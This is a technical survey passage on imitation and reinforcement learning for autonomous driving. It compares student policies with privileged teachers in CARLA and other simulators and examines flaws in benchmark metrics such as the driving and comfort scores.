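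They also built a road scene in CARLA in which a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half of the trials. The teacher knows in advance whether the child is there, slows down if so, and otherwise drives past at the speed limit. The student, which has only a front camera, approaches fast and brakes when the child appears, which is too late to be sure of stopping. It saves time only in the trials where the teacher slows down for the child. As at the junctions with hidden hazards, a safe student would be slower than this teacher. If a student with less information passes blind spots faster than its teacher does, the most likely explanation is the imitation gap.

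To fix this, Warrington and colleagues propose retraining the teacher so that its actions earn the most reward when the student copies them. The student then avoided the collisions. However, the method needs a teacher that can learn, and many teachers used for driving are fixed programs.

Some useful actions never appear in a privileged teacher's driving. A careful driver edges forward to see past a parked van, but a teacher that already knows what is behind it has no reason to. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, gives the general result that if the teacher takes an action with probability at most ε, the best student under the usual loss also takes it with probability at most ε. In another test by Warrington and colleagues, the student could press a button to see where the danger was, but it never learned to do so and averaged −54, when 2 was possible.

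### When copying a better-informed teacher still works

Hidden information harms the student only if it affects both the teacher's action and whether that action is right. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example based on drone footage of motorway traffic. The human driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't see. In the paper's simplified model, the driver scores a perfect 1, while a student that exactly reproduces the filmed behaviour scores 0.5. If the tail light influenced the driver but made no difference to the outcome, the student could copy the driver and score just as well.

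Their general condition is that, given what the student observes, the teacher's choice of action must carry no information about the outcome beyond the action's own effect. A diagram of causes and effects can guarantee successful imitation if and only if this condition holds. In some cases where it fails, the exact probabilities in the data may still make imitation possible.

Repeated observations can also narrow the gap. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a student whose observations are unreliable with probability δ at each step. If the world changes predictably, a student that combines all its observations loses an amount of order δ, however long the task. If the world also changes at random, old observations go out of date, and in the worst case the difference between the student's and the teacher's behaviour grows in proportion to δ times the number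 of steps, until it reaches its maximum. A student can therefore learn more about a parked van by looking at it for longer, but it learns little from an earlier look at a pedestrian who may change direction at any moment.

A teacher that performs better can also be harder to copy. In driving tests in *OPTED* (2026), two teachers with a memory of past events scored higher than one without. But their students drove only 66% and 56% as far between infractions as their teachers, compared with 90% for the student of the teacher without memory. This is partly because the students had no access to the history behind their teachers' decisions. Nguyen and colleagues found in CARLA that removing some of a teacher's privileges improved its student.

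Experiments outside driving have given similar results. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained students to assign patients to doctors. Students of a teacher that planned for several possible futures did better than students of a teacher that knew the future. Song and colleagues, working with simulated walking robots, got better students from teachers trained with more random disturbance than the students would face. Their explanation is that such a teacher takes similar actions in similar states, so a student loses less by confusing two of those states.

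A student can also learn to detect when its teacher had information it lacks. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model on pairs of demonstrations from the same situation. If seeing one demonstration helps the model predict the other, both teachers must have had information that the model lacks. In a frozen-lake test where the weak patch of ice was visible half of the time, a model corrected this way crossed when the patch was visible and rejected every crossing when it was hidden. The same approach could make a driving student slow down at a blind spot, although it would need at least two demonstrations with the same hidden hazard.

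### Ranking safety above speed

A student with the same information as its teacher can still be faster because it ranks its aims differently. A lexicographic order compares plans the way a dictionary orders words: the most important aim decides, and the next one matters only if there is a tie. With collision risk C first and efficiency E second, plan x is better than plan y if

C(x) < C(y), or C(x) = C(y) and E(x) > E(y)

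A weighted sum instead gives each plan a single score, such as E − λC, where λ converts collisions into units of efficiency. Suppose plan A takes 40 seconds with a collision risk of one in a million, and plan B takes 35 seconds with a risk of three in a million. The lexicographic order selects A. The weighted sum selects B unless λ exceeds 2.5 million seconds per collision, or about 29 days. For any fixed λ, a large enough saving in time outweighs some extra risk.

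A strict lexicographic order has the opposite problem. It would select plan A even if A took an hour longer and its risk were lower by only one in a trillion. Speed would almost never affect the choice, because measured risks are rarely exactly equal.

Rulebooks are a more flexible way to set priorities. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed them for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. A rule against harming people, for example, could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more, x violates some higher-priority rule less. When all the rules are strictly ranked, this is a lexicographic order. Designers may combine rules into a weighted sum only if the rules have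 equal rank, so no amount of comfort can compensate for breaking a higher-priority safety rule.

In one example, an obstacle partly blocks the road. The car can stop, squeeze past within its lane, or take either of two wider paths that cross the lane boundary. The most important rule is not to get stuck. If staying in lane ranks second, the car squeezes past. If keeping a minimum distance from the obstacle ranks second, it takes the shorter of the two wider paths. A teacher and a student with the same rules and the same view of the road could therefore drive differently because they rank the rules differently.

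### When a threshold creates the tie

The two wider paths tie on clearance because both keep at least the minimum distance, and any extra room doesn't count. Lexicographic methods usually rely on thresholds like this to give lower-priority aims some influence. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the threshold as the value beyond which the user no longer cares about improvement. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the idea to a driving policy by capping the value of each aim at its threshold before considering the next.

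Suppose a car is about to cross another car's path, and a plan counts as safe if it leaves a gap of at least 1.5 seconds between them. Of two plans that meet this standard, the teacher takes the smoother one and the student takes the faster one, which saves four seconds. By this standard, the student's plan is more efficient and just as safe, only less comfortable. That description would be correct if both plans left the same gap.

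But suppose the teacher's plan leaves a gap of 3.0 seconds and the student's leaves 1.6, which is 1.4 seconds less margin. The two plans tie only because the rule does not count any gap beyond 1.5 seconds. The table shows the effect of the lost margin, assuming that neither driver reacts and that errors in predicting the gap follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, which is also an invented figure.

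| | Teacher's plan | Student's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted gap | 3.0 s | 1.6 s |
| Shortfall below the 1.5 s threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the real gap is below 1.5 s | 0.1% | 42% |
| Chance that there is no gap at all | 1 in a billion | 7 in 10,000 |
| Average gap in the worst 5% of cases | 1.97 s | 0.57 s |

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) applies thresholds to a measure of risk instead of to a single prediction. One such measure is the average of the worst outcomes, shown in the last row of the table. If the threshold of 1.5 seconds applied to that row, only the teacher's plan would pass. Using a risk measure makes false ties less likely, but they can still occur because the method treats all risks on the acceptable side of the threshold as equal. If the threshold for that row were 0.5 seconds, the two plans would tie again.

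Anyone who reports a gain from tie-breaking should therefore report the underlying gaps and repeat the comparison at several thresholds. Here the tie disappears when the required gap rises from 1.5 to 1.7 seconds.

### When caution saves nobody

Some of a teacher's delays don't improve safety. Suppose two cars reach a four-way stop at the same moment and each will go only if the other is clearly yielding, so both wait. If the standoff lasts eight seconds and each car needs four seconds to cross, the first car is clear after 12 seconds and the second after 16. With a fixed right of way, such as priority for the car on the right, they are clear after four and eight seconds. Each car saves eight seconds, and they still cross one at a time.

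This gain depends on both drivers following the same rule. If both believe they have priority, the rule causes the conflict it was meant to prevent. Giving priority to the car on the right also fails when four cars arrive together, because each has another car on its right.

When no fixed rule determines whether a car should go, it can test what the other driver will do. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes a planner that edges into an unprotected left turn, watches whether the oncoming car yields, and then proceeds or holds back. In the same scene, one comparison planner got stuck in a standoff and another waited unnecessarily for the oncoming car to pass. The new planner had no collisions and one standoff in 20 simulated runs. This is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because a planner that crashed in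 14% of such turns would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a collision.

### Gains taken from other road users

A planner that edges forward gets its turn sooner because another driver slows down. At a standoff this can benefit both drivers, but an assertive policy can also save time by making drivers with the right of way brake. If a student saves five seconds by pulling out early but delays each of three following cars by two seconds, total travel time rises by one second, even though a test that times only the student records a five-second gain.

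Reward training can produce such a policy if the reward ignores effects on other people. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes an agent that cut straight into a main road without negotiating. Its reward covered only avoiding collisions, driving faster and reaching the target, so it received no penalty for making another driver brake.

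A policy can also become more efficient by making pedestrians give way. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on a policy that learned by driving among copies of itself. In one set of crosswalk scenes, it stopped for the pedestrian in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71%, and drove across in front of them in the other 15%. A collision count leaves out this last group if the pedestrian stops in time.

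A rulebook can include these effects. In a motorway-merging test, Wongpiromsarn uses a separate rule for braking by the vehicle behind, alongside the rules for collisions, headway and comfort. Censi and colleagues show how a rulebook can prioritise avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault over avoiding those that others cause. That ranking gives lower priority to avoiding a rear-end crash after the car cuts in, unless the rulebook counts a crash forced by the cut-in as the car's fault.

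Testers can detect such gains by running the teacher and the student through the same scenes, in traffic that reacts, and recording the delay and hardest braking of nearby road users who had the right of way. Drivers who were supposed to give way should not be counted, since they lose nothing unfairly by doing so. If the student is faster only because it takes gaps the teacher overlooked, these figures should be the same as the teacher's.

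Researchers can then repeat the scenes with a growing share of drivers who don't yield. If the student's collisions rise much faster than the teacher's, its speed depended on other drivers braking. Log replay is the extreme case, because no other car yields. The informative crashes there are those in which the student entered the path of a car that had priority.

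## CARLA experiments with rule-based teachers

In CARLA, researchers can run a student and its teacher on the same routes and count every collision. Most of the teachers are rule-based planners with privileged information. Several students complete more of their routes than these teachers, but nearly all of those students have more collisions.

### How the driving score averages routes

A CARLA test consists of N routes, and the driving score is

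DS = (1/N) Σ R_i P_i

where R_i is the percentage of route i that the car completed and P_i is its infraction score on that route. Because the multiplication comes before the averaging, repeated collisions on one route soon stop affecting the score. After five vehicle collisions, P_i is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. Any number of further collisions can cost that route at most another 8 points, which is 0.2 points of the average in a test of 36 routes.

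The policy in *TransFuser* benefited from this. The paper's test, Longest6, has 36 routes of about 1.5 km in six towns, with as many vehicles as the simulator allows. The student completed more of the routes than the teacher (93.4% against 88.7%) but had a much worse infraction score (0.50 against 0.86). Its driving score was only about 40% lower (47 against 77), although it hit vehicles nine times as often (2.45 against 0.28 per kilometre). On a few motorway routes, the student failed to merge into dense traffic and hit one car after another.

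### Where the extra completion came from

The student's lead of 4.7 percentage points amounts to fewer than two of the 36 routes. The student led because fewer of its trips ended early. Per kilometre, the teacher got stuck 0.13 times and ran out of time 0.08 times, compared with 0.10 and 0.06 for the student. Each drove roughly 50 km, so about ten of the teacher's trips and eight of the student's went unfinished. Faster driving probably doesn't explain the lead, since the teacher never aimed for more than 4 m/s (14 km/h) and the training data contained no faster driving to copy.

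A handwritten rule may account for some of this. Cloned policies tend to stay still after stopping, because a stationary car in the training data usually remains stationary. The researchers therefore made the student creep forward for 1.5 seconds whenever it had stood still for 55 seconds, unless its laser scanner detected something just ahead. Completion gained this way is not evidence of what the student learned.

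The student may also have completed more of the route because it failed to copy the teacher's caution. *TransFuser* reports a relevant experiment in which the laser check ran throughout the drive instead of only while creeping, so that the car braked for anything directly in front of it. For a version with a single network instead of the usual three, the infraction score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and completion hardly changed (91.0% to 90.7%). For a version that used only camera images, completion fell from 94.8% to 90.4%, which removed nearly three-quarters of its lead over the teacher. By this test, missing caution explains almost none of the lead in one version and most of it in the other. The test is incomplete, because both versions' infraction scores remained far below the teacher's 0.86 even with the extra braking.

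*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) presents TransFuser++, an improved version of the earlier student. On Longest6 it completed 94% of its route distance, compared with 90% for its teacher. That lead is about as large as the earlier student's, but TransFuser++ hit only 0.83 vehicles per kilometre, a third as many. If completing more of the route had required more collisions, the lead should have shrunk. However, the teacher had also changed and drove up to twice as fast, so this is not a controlled comparison. TransFuser++ still hit four times as many vehicles as its teacher. In two towns withheld from training, it completed 99% of its route distance and hit 0.63 vehicles per kilometre, while its teacher completed 95% and hit 0.02.

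Jaeger and colleagues also tested caution more directly. Their teacher always aims for one of four speeds: 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h. The student's network assigns a probability to each. When the car drove at the most likely speed, it hit 1.25 vehicles per kilometre. When it drove at the probability-weighted average, it hit 0.83, because even a modest chance of having to stop made it slow down early. Completion was 88% in both cases, so always taking the teacher's most frequent action led to more collisions without improving completion.

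The same researchers explain that these students rarely get lost because they learn to steer towards target points, which are map positions that CARLA supplies about 30 metres apart in the centre of the lane. Steering towards the next point corrects accumulated steering errors. Replacing simple instructions such as "turn right" with target points raised completion from 56% to 84%. Target points help a student keep up with its teacher, but they can't explain why a student would do better, because the teacher already follows the exact route.

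A student's lack of caution can still help it complete a route in at least one way. *PlanT 2.0* describes a student whose training data contained no crashes. After a crash it keeps accelerating, often into further collisions. Sometimes it pushes free and resumes the route, which can raise its score despite the penalties. The same student misjudges overtaking. Its teacher, PDM-Lite, pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, so the training data never shows a car starting to pull out into oncoming traffic. When the researchers rotated the student's car by 10 to 15 degrees in front of an obstacle, with traffic approaching, its planned speed jumped to that of normal driving.

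The students' lack of caution probably accounts for part of their lead in completion, and the share varies between students. The teachers' mistakes account for some of the rest.

### The closest case to a student that beats its teacher

A brief search of the CARLA literature found no student that clearly beats its own teacher on both completion and infractions. The closest is the model in *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022), which used the same teacher and test routes as *TransFuser*. It completed 93.6% of its route distance, compared with 88.7% for the teacher, and its infraction score was 0.87, against the teacher's 0.86.

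The model receives the exact position, size and speed of nearby vehicles from the simulator, which gives it a big advantage over students that drive by camera. The teacher also receives the vehicles' current steering and throttle, which it uses to predict where they will go.

Renz and colleagues trace the improvement to a fault in the teacher. It sometimes enters a junction, predicts a collision and stops in the middle, where it blocks traffic or gets hit. The student waits before entering. The researchers suggest that it learned a smoother version of the teacher's abrupt rule, which resembles the removal of random errors. This explanation is plausible, but they illustrate the fault with example scenes and don't report how many of the extra kilometres it explains.

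The safety result is also uncertain. The student hit 0.31 vehicles per kilometre and the teacher 0.28. Each drove about 150 km over three runs, enough for some 40 to 50 collisions. Even if those collisions were independent, the data would be consistent with the student having anywhere from 0.09 fewer to 0.15 more collisions per kilometre than the teacher. The student would therefore count as non-inferior only if the margin δ were at least about 0.15 collisions per kilometre, more than half the teacher's collision rate.

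The model also could not perceive pedestrians. *PlanT 2.0* explains that the original model's inputs left them out, and that cars in this version of the benchmark drove so slowly that pedestrians hardly mattered. A policy could therefore match its teacher's infraction score and still be unacceptable on any real street.

The advantage over the teacher disappeared when the model relied on sensors. With a separate network to detect vehicles from camera and laser data, it completed 88.2% of its route distance, slightly less than the teacher, and hit 0.97 vehicles per kilometre. The planner's training was the same in both cases, but the sensors gave it poorer information, including a narrower view to the sides and none to the rear.

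The successor model in *PlanT 2.0* learned from PDM-Lite and also receives its inputs from the simulator. On Longest6 v2, an updated version of the same routes, it had a driving score of 74.7, compared with 73 for PDM-Lite. It completed slightly less of the routes (98.8% against 100%), so its higher score must come from fewer or lighter infractions overall. But it hit 0.03 pedestrians per kilometre, while PDM-Lite hit none. On the more difficult Bench2Drive routes, it finished 83.8% without an infraction, compared with 92.3% for PDM-Lite.

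### Making the teacher easier to copy

Nguyen and colleagues observed that students performed much worse than their teacher, PDM-Lite, and asked whether the teacher was part of the problem. They identified three asymmetries between teacher and student and tried to reduce each one.

| Asymmetry | How teacher and student differ | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The teacher reacts to road users and traffic lights outside the student's view | The teacher ignores whatever the cameras can't show, allowing for weather and darkness, and limits its speed to that of nearby traffic |
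| Uncertainty | The teacher knows exact speeds and accelerations, so it can leave very small margins | The teacher also brakes for visible hazards nearby, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming cars as larger than they are when it turns across their path |
| Intent | The teacher follows a detailed route, while the student receives a single target point | The student receives the previous, current and next target points and combines them with its camera data earlier |

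The small margins are a hazard for a student. *PlanT 2.0* reports that PDM-Lite passes so close to obstacles that slight errors in its student's planned path led to sideswipes. The teacher didn't have this problem, even though it used the same controller. Wider margins would help but would reduce efficiency somewhat.

To measure the effect of the first two changes, Nguyen and colleagues trained the same network on equal amounts of data from the old and new teachers. With the new teacher, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2 and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive, although the new teacher itself scored no better than the old one on Longest6 v2. They then changed the student. Its Longest6 v2 score rose to 40.7 when they removed a small module that pulled the planned path towards the target point at the last step, and to 42.1 when they also supplied three target points.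 The new teacher accounted for more than half of the total improvement on Longest6 v2, which is good evidence that a teacher's own score does not reliably predict how well its student will drive.

Although both teachers had a driving score of 73 on Longest6 v2, PDM-Lite completed 100% of its route distance and the new teacher only 93%. The new teacher must therefore have lost less to infractions, which means it drove more carefully but less efficiently than PDM-Lite.

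For the final comparison, the researchers enlarged the dataset from 40 to 73 hours of driving and tested several combinations of sensors. All the new students in the table learned from the new teacher, and the last one uses a larger image network.

| Driver | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate | Longest6 v2 driving score | Longest6 v2 completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, the earlier student | 83.5 | 67.3% | 23 | 70% |
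| New student, 360° cameras | 91.6 | 79.5% | 43 | 85% |
| New student, 360° cameras and laser | 94.7 | 85.6% | 52 | 88% |
| New student, 360° cameras and radar | 94.2 | 85.3% | 52 | 88% |
| New student, 360° cameras, laser and radar | 95.0 | 84.3% | 54 | 89% |
| New student, 140° cameras, laser and radar | 94.7 | 82.1% | 57 | 99% |
| The same with a larger network | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 | 91% |
| PDM-Lite, the old teacher | 97.0 | 92.3% | 73 | 100% |
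| The new teacher | 96.8 | 96.6% | 73 | 93% |

One student completed 99% of its route distance, compared with 93% for its teacher, but the student scored 57 and the teacher 73. Dividing score by completion gives a rough average infraction score of 0.58 for the student and 0.78 for the teacher. If every infraction were a vehicle collision, the student would have had about one collision per route and the teacher about one every two routes.

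The results only partly support the idea that this student gained its extra completion by dropping the caution that the researchers had added to the teacher. The larger network is consistent with it, since it completed eight points less than the 99% student and lost less to infractions. But the version with 360° cameras completed ten points less and still lost almost as much to infractions. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, completes 100%, so the student is ahead of its teacher only because the researchers had made the teacher more cautious.

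The lead in completion disappears in a town withheld from training. On 20 routes there, averaging 12.4 km, the best student completed 40% of the distance and PDM-Lite completed 83%. On the normalised driving score, which removes the reward for stopping early, the student scored 4.0 and PDM-Lite scored 58.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to the compounding errors of behaviour cloning and suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as remedies.

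### A reward-trained policy and an emergency brake

Reinforcement learning does not depend on a teacher's habits, so it might avoid some of these problems. In *PlanRL*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a reward much like Roach's and compared it with CARLA's rule-based Autopilot, which served only as a reference driver.

The policy receives a top-down picture of the road and its users, built from the simulator's exact data. It chooses an acceleration and a sideways position relative to the route, and a planner turns these into a path for the next second. The planner reduces any sideways movement that the car could not physically make. The researchers then added an emergency-brake rule from earlier work. They tested each driver on 76 routes in the six training towns.

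| Measure | Autopilot | Policy | Policy with brake rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route completion | 90% | 99% | 93% |
| Vehicle collisions per km | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Red lights run per km | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Times stuck per km | 1.05 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Driving score | 72 | 80 | 81 |

Without the rule, the policy completed more of its routes than the Autopilot and ran far fewer red lights, but it hit about a third more vehicles. Adding the rule brought its vehicle collisions below the Autopilot's and cut its lead in route completion from nine points to three. The driving score rose by one point, so the score alone would not have shown this trade-off.

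Some of the lost completion was unnecessary for safety. Lim and colleagues attribute the loss to overly conservative braking, and their results for Roach support this explanation. The same rule cut Roach's vehicle collisions from 0.31 to 0.14 per kilometre, exactly as it did for the new policy, but lowered its completion by only one point, from 96% to 95%. The efficiency lost to a safety rule evidently depends on the policy it is applied to.

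Two further tests in dense traffic, with 25 routes each, had similar results. With the brake rule, the policy's route completion was 99% and 91%, compared with 92% and 85% for the Autopilot. The policy hit 0.05 and 0.36 vehicles per kilometre, compared with 0.06 and 0.91 for the Autopilot. Pedestrian collisions were at or close to zero for both drivers in all three tests. These results are close to a Pareto improvement on a rule-based expert, but the policy needed a handwritten safety rule to achieve them.

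However, the expert was a weak baseline. It ran a red light about every two kilometres on the 76 routes and more than once per kilometre in both dense-traffic tests. On the main routes, its results also varied between runs by about four points in completion and 0.10 vehicle collisions per kilometre, so the policy's lead there is uncertain.

### Speed and comfort in Bench2Drive

Route completion is a poor measure of speed, but Bench2Drive also measures efficiency by comparing the car's speed with that of the surrounding traffic. This is the closest thing CARLA has to a standard measure of speed. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran eight published drivers on all 220 routes. PDM-Lite, a rule-based teacher, had the highest efficiency, at 251, as well as the highest success rate and driving score. SimLingo, a camera-based student that builds on PDM-Lite,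 reached an efficiency of 226, and the student of Nguyen and colleagues reached 207. The new teacher was not among the eight, so the comparison doesn't show whether its student drives faster than it does.

Bench2Drive's comfort score might indicate how much that speed reduces passengers' comfort. It divides each trip into one-second segments and checks six quantities in each, including acceleration, turning rate and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). A segment counts as comfortable only if all six stay within limits derived from human driving.

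Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across the eight drivers, its correlation with time spent stationary was 0.97. A stationary car passes every check, and each second it waits adds another comfortable segment. Errors in the code make a moving car fail almost every time. For example, the code is written for ten measurements per second, but CARLA records twenty, which doubles the calculated jerk. It also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which makes the rates about 57 times too high. UniAD and VAD, two widely cited driving models, stood still for almost half the time and had the highest comfort scores and the lowest driving scores.

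The researchers corrected the code and divided each route by distance, so waiting no longer added anything. The correlation with stationary time fell to 0.06, and the ranking changed completely, with SimLingo dropping from third to last. Faster drivers now tended to be less comfortable, with a correlation of −0.69 between comfort and efficiency, but eight drivers are too few to be sure. Any earlier finding that a student was more comfortable than its teacher could simply mean that the student got stuck more often.

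They also found that the benchmark's default controller can override a model's steering. The controller calculates one steering angle from the model's planned path and another that points straight at the next target point. It uses the target-point angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off its planned path. In some situations the controller did this in more than half of video frames, and it could cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

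When the researchers disabled the override on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20 and its success rate from 30% to zero, while VAD's score stayed at 52. A car with no sensors, driving at a constant 5 m/s towards the target points, scored 49 on the same routes. UniAD's published scores therefore partly measured the benchmark's own steering. Of the eight drivers, only UniAD and VAD use the default controller, so the fault doesn't affect the comparison of PDM-Lite with SimLingo or with the student of Nguyen and colleagues.

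### The limits of scripted traffic and programmed teachers

With a programmed teacher, researchers can trace causes by changing one rule, retraining the same student and measuring the difference. They can't do this with a human driver. When a student does better than its teacher, researchers can look for the faulty rule responsible.

It is much harder to establish this way whether the student is safe, because the teachers crash so often. The teacher in *TransFuser* has 0.28 vehicle collisions per kilometre, or about one every 3.6 km. The traffic was as dense as the simulator allows, and some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, but a student that matches this rate has not shown that it could drive on a public road. The penalties also leave out some dangerous driving. According to *PlanT 2.0*, CARLA does not penalise a vehicle collision if the tested car is stationary, so a car that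 stops in the path of another may escape a penalty.

A further problem is that a student can memorise scripted hazards. In one Bench2Drive situation, a parked car pulls out in front of the tested car. *PlanT 2.0* reports that its model learned to brake before the parked car had moved, probably because this arrangement of parked cars occurs nowhere else in CARLA. The simulator times the parked car's move by the tested car's speed, so braking early delays the move. The model had never encountered a late move in training, and once it was within six metres, it planned to accelerate to 36 km/h into the parked car's path.

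## Traffic simulations with reward or several teachers

Most of the CARLA students learned from one teacher's actions and little else, so they had no way to learn which of its habits wasted time. A student can learn this from a reward, and a second teacher can demonstrate an alternative. Researchers have tried both in simpler traffic simulations, often with a single manoeuvre such as a merge. Only one of these experiments measured both speed and crashes for a student and its own teacher. The student was faster and crashed no more often, but its teacher was a weak driver.

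### Advice at the start, reward throughout

*TeLL-Drive* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the teacher. The model receives a description of the traffic, an estimate of the time to each possible conflict and examples of similar situations from a small memory. It recommends one of five actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The student receives these recommendations only during the first 10% of training, which lasts at least 100,000 steps.

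Early in training, the student maximises its reward subject to the condition

D_KL(π_S, π_T) ≤ σ

where D_KL measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's. The limit σ starts small and grows, so the student gradually becomes free to disagree.

Suppose the teacher enters a junction only when the next car is at least six seconds away. At first the student does nearly the same. Later it sometimes enters when the next car is five seconds away. If those trips end sooner and without a crash, the student earns more reward and makes that choice more often. If they end in crashes, the penalties push it back towards six seconds. The teacher gets the student through enough trips to make such comparisons possible, and the reward determines which gap the student learns to accept.

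The student succeeded more often than its teacher in all three test tasks. However, Xu and colleagues don't report the teacher's speed or how many test trips they ran. They do report speeds for DiLu, an earlier system in which a language model makes every decision. DiLu serves here as a reference driver.

| Task | Student's success | Student's speed | DiLu's success | DiLu's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
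| Left turn at a junction without signals | 88% | 7.4 m/s | 57% | 7.3 m/s |
| Merging from a ramp | 91% | 16.5 m/s | 46% | 14.9 m/s |
| Cruising on a four-lane road | 100% | 23.5 m/s | 78% | 23.4 m/s |

The student was at least as fast as DiLu and succeeded much more often. Speed means little without the success rate, because one policy trained without a teacher averaged 28.3 m/s in the merging task but never completed a merge.

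GPT-4o-mini is a small model with no special training in driving, so outperforming it is a modest achievement. In the cruising task, versions of the student trained without the teacher reached similar rewards by the end of training, so the teacher mainly made learning faster.

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports the teacher's speed. The student has to reach the right-hand lane of a busy motorway. It earns reward for speed and for getting closer to that lane, and loses reward for a collision. A separate safety cost rises when the gap to a nearby car is shorter than the distance the student covers in 1.2 seconds. At 20 m/s that distance is 24 m, and a gap of 12 m gives a safety cost of 0.5.

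During training, the teacher takes over for the rest of a trip once the cost passes a threshold, which rises as the student needs fewer takeovers. The teacher also influences how the student values its actions. The training target for action a in state s is

r + β log π_T(a | s) + γV(s′)

where r is the reward, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state and γ is the discount factor. The logarithm is zero for an action the teacher is certain to take and strongly negative for one it would hardly ever take. Its weight, β, grows while the student exceeds its safety limit and shrinks as the student becomes safer. Disagreeing with the teacher is therefore expensive only while the student drives dangerously.

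Huang and colleagues ran 100 test trips for each of several random seeds. These are the results in medium traffic:

| Driver | Average speed | Trips with a crash | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 18.8 m/s | 1% | 0.25 |
| Student before training | 20.3 m/s | 75% | 1.96 |
| Student after training | 21.8 m/s | 1% | 0.11 |
| Policy with a reward and a safety limit but no teacher | 20.3 m/s | 5% | 0.68 |
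| Student with fixed takeover rules and no other guidance | 20.1 m/s | 39% | 0.75 |

On these measures, the trained student is a Pareto improvement on its teacher. The policy trained without a teacher was also faster than the teacher, so much of the extra speed probably came from the reward. The teacher's guidance appears to have mainly improved safety, and only when the training method used it well. With fixed takeover rules alone, the student crashed in 39% of trips.

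But the teacher was not a strong driver. It had trained in a simpler environment that rewarded only the distance it moved at each step, and it had never learned to reach a particular lane. Huang and colleagues describe it as a source of low-risk behaviour, not as a complete controller. The equal crash rates are also imprecise. One crash in 100 trips is consistent with a true rate from almost zero to about 5%, and the range would still be wide after several hundred trips.

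When the researchers replayed recorded traffic from US Highway 101, the student kept its speed, at 21.9 m/s, but crashed in 9% of trips. Replayed cars do not brake for the student, which may explain some of these crashes. They report no result for the teacher in this traffic, so the Pareto improvement has been shown only where the other cars follow the simulator's rules.

A theorem in the same paper limits how far the total reward during training, when teacher and student share the driving, can differ from the teacher's:

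|J(π_mix) − J(π_T)| ≤ √2 (1 − ω) R √(−log δ) / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest possible reward per step, ω is the share of the disagreement between the two drivers that occurs while the teacher is in control, and δ is the lowest probability the student gives to any action. With the paper's γ of 0.99 and five actions, the limit is larger than the greatest possible difference in reward unless ω exceeds about 99.4%. The theorem is therefore almost uninformative about a student that does most of its own driving.

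### Switching between a timid and an aggressive driver

Some teachers are good at only one aspect of driving. In *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) built a system called H-REIL by cloning a timid driver and an aggressive one, then using reinforcement learning to train a third policy that decides every few steps which clone should drive. That policy's reward includes a penalty for time and a very large penalty for a collision.

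The best possible switching policy can't earn less reward than either clone alone, because always choosing the same clone is one of its options. Random switching has no such guarantee. For example, it might enter a junction aggressively and then switch to timid driving in front of an oncoming car. The guarantee covers only the total reward, so even the best switching policy could have a few more collisions if it saved enough time.

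The researchers tested H-REIL in five scenarios designed to produce near-accidents, including a left turn with a lorry hiding the oncoming car. Each driver made 100 test runs per scenario. In CARLA, H-REIL collided about as often as the timid clone but finished sooner, and it collided less often than the aggressive clone. In a simpler simulator, it used the timid clone where the two cars' paths might cross and the aggressive one elsewhere.

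This is close to a Pareto improvement on the timid clone, but the evidence is thin. The collision rate excludes about half of the runs, in which a collision was impossible or the other car was absent. That leaves roughly 50 runs per scenario, and even a driver with no collisions in 50 runs could have a true collision rate of almost 6%. The results also don't show that H-REIL outperformed its teachers, because they compare it with the clones, not with the hand-coded rules and the human driver that the clones copied.

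A policy cloned from both drivers' examples did not learn when to switch between them. In 500 runs of one scenario, its successful trips took either 20–22 seconds, like the aggressive driver's, or 25–28 seconds, like the timid driver's. As the theory of selecting among teachers predicts, combining teachers helps only if something, here the reward, indicates which teacher is better in each situation.

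### Choosing a planner for each situation

Researchers can also make the selection before training. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used three rule-based planners as teachers. IDM follows the car in front, IDM-MOBIL adds lane changes, and PDM-Closed generates several possible paths, scores them and picks one. It divided the driving into 59 types of situation and, for each type, took the examples from the planner with the best closed-loop score. The student, a language model that also processes images, learned to write out the planner's reasoning and then predict its path.

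The table gives the share of predictions that missed the target path by more than a set distance within three seconds. The dataset came from 520 scenarios, and the researchers reserved 15% of them for testing.

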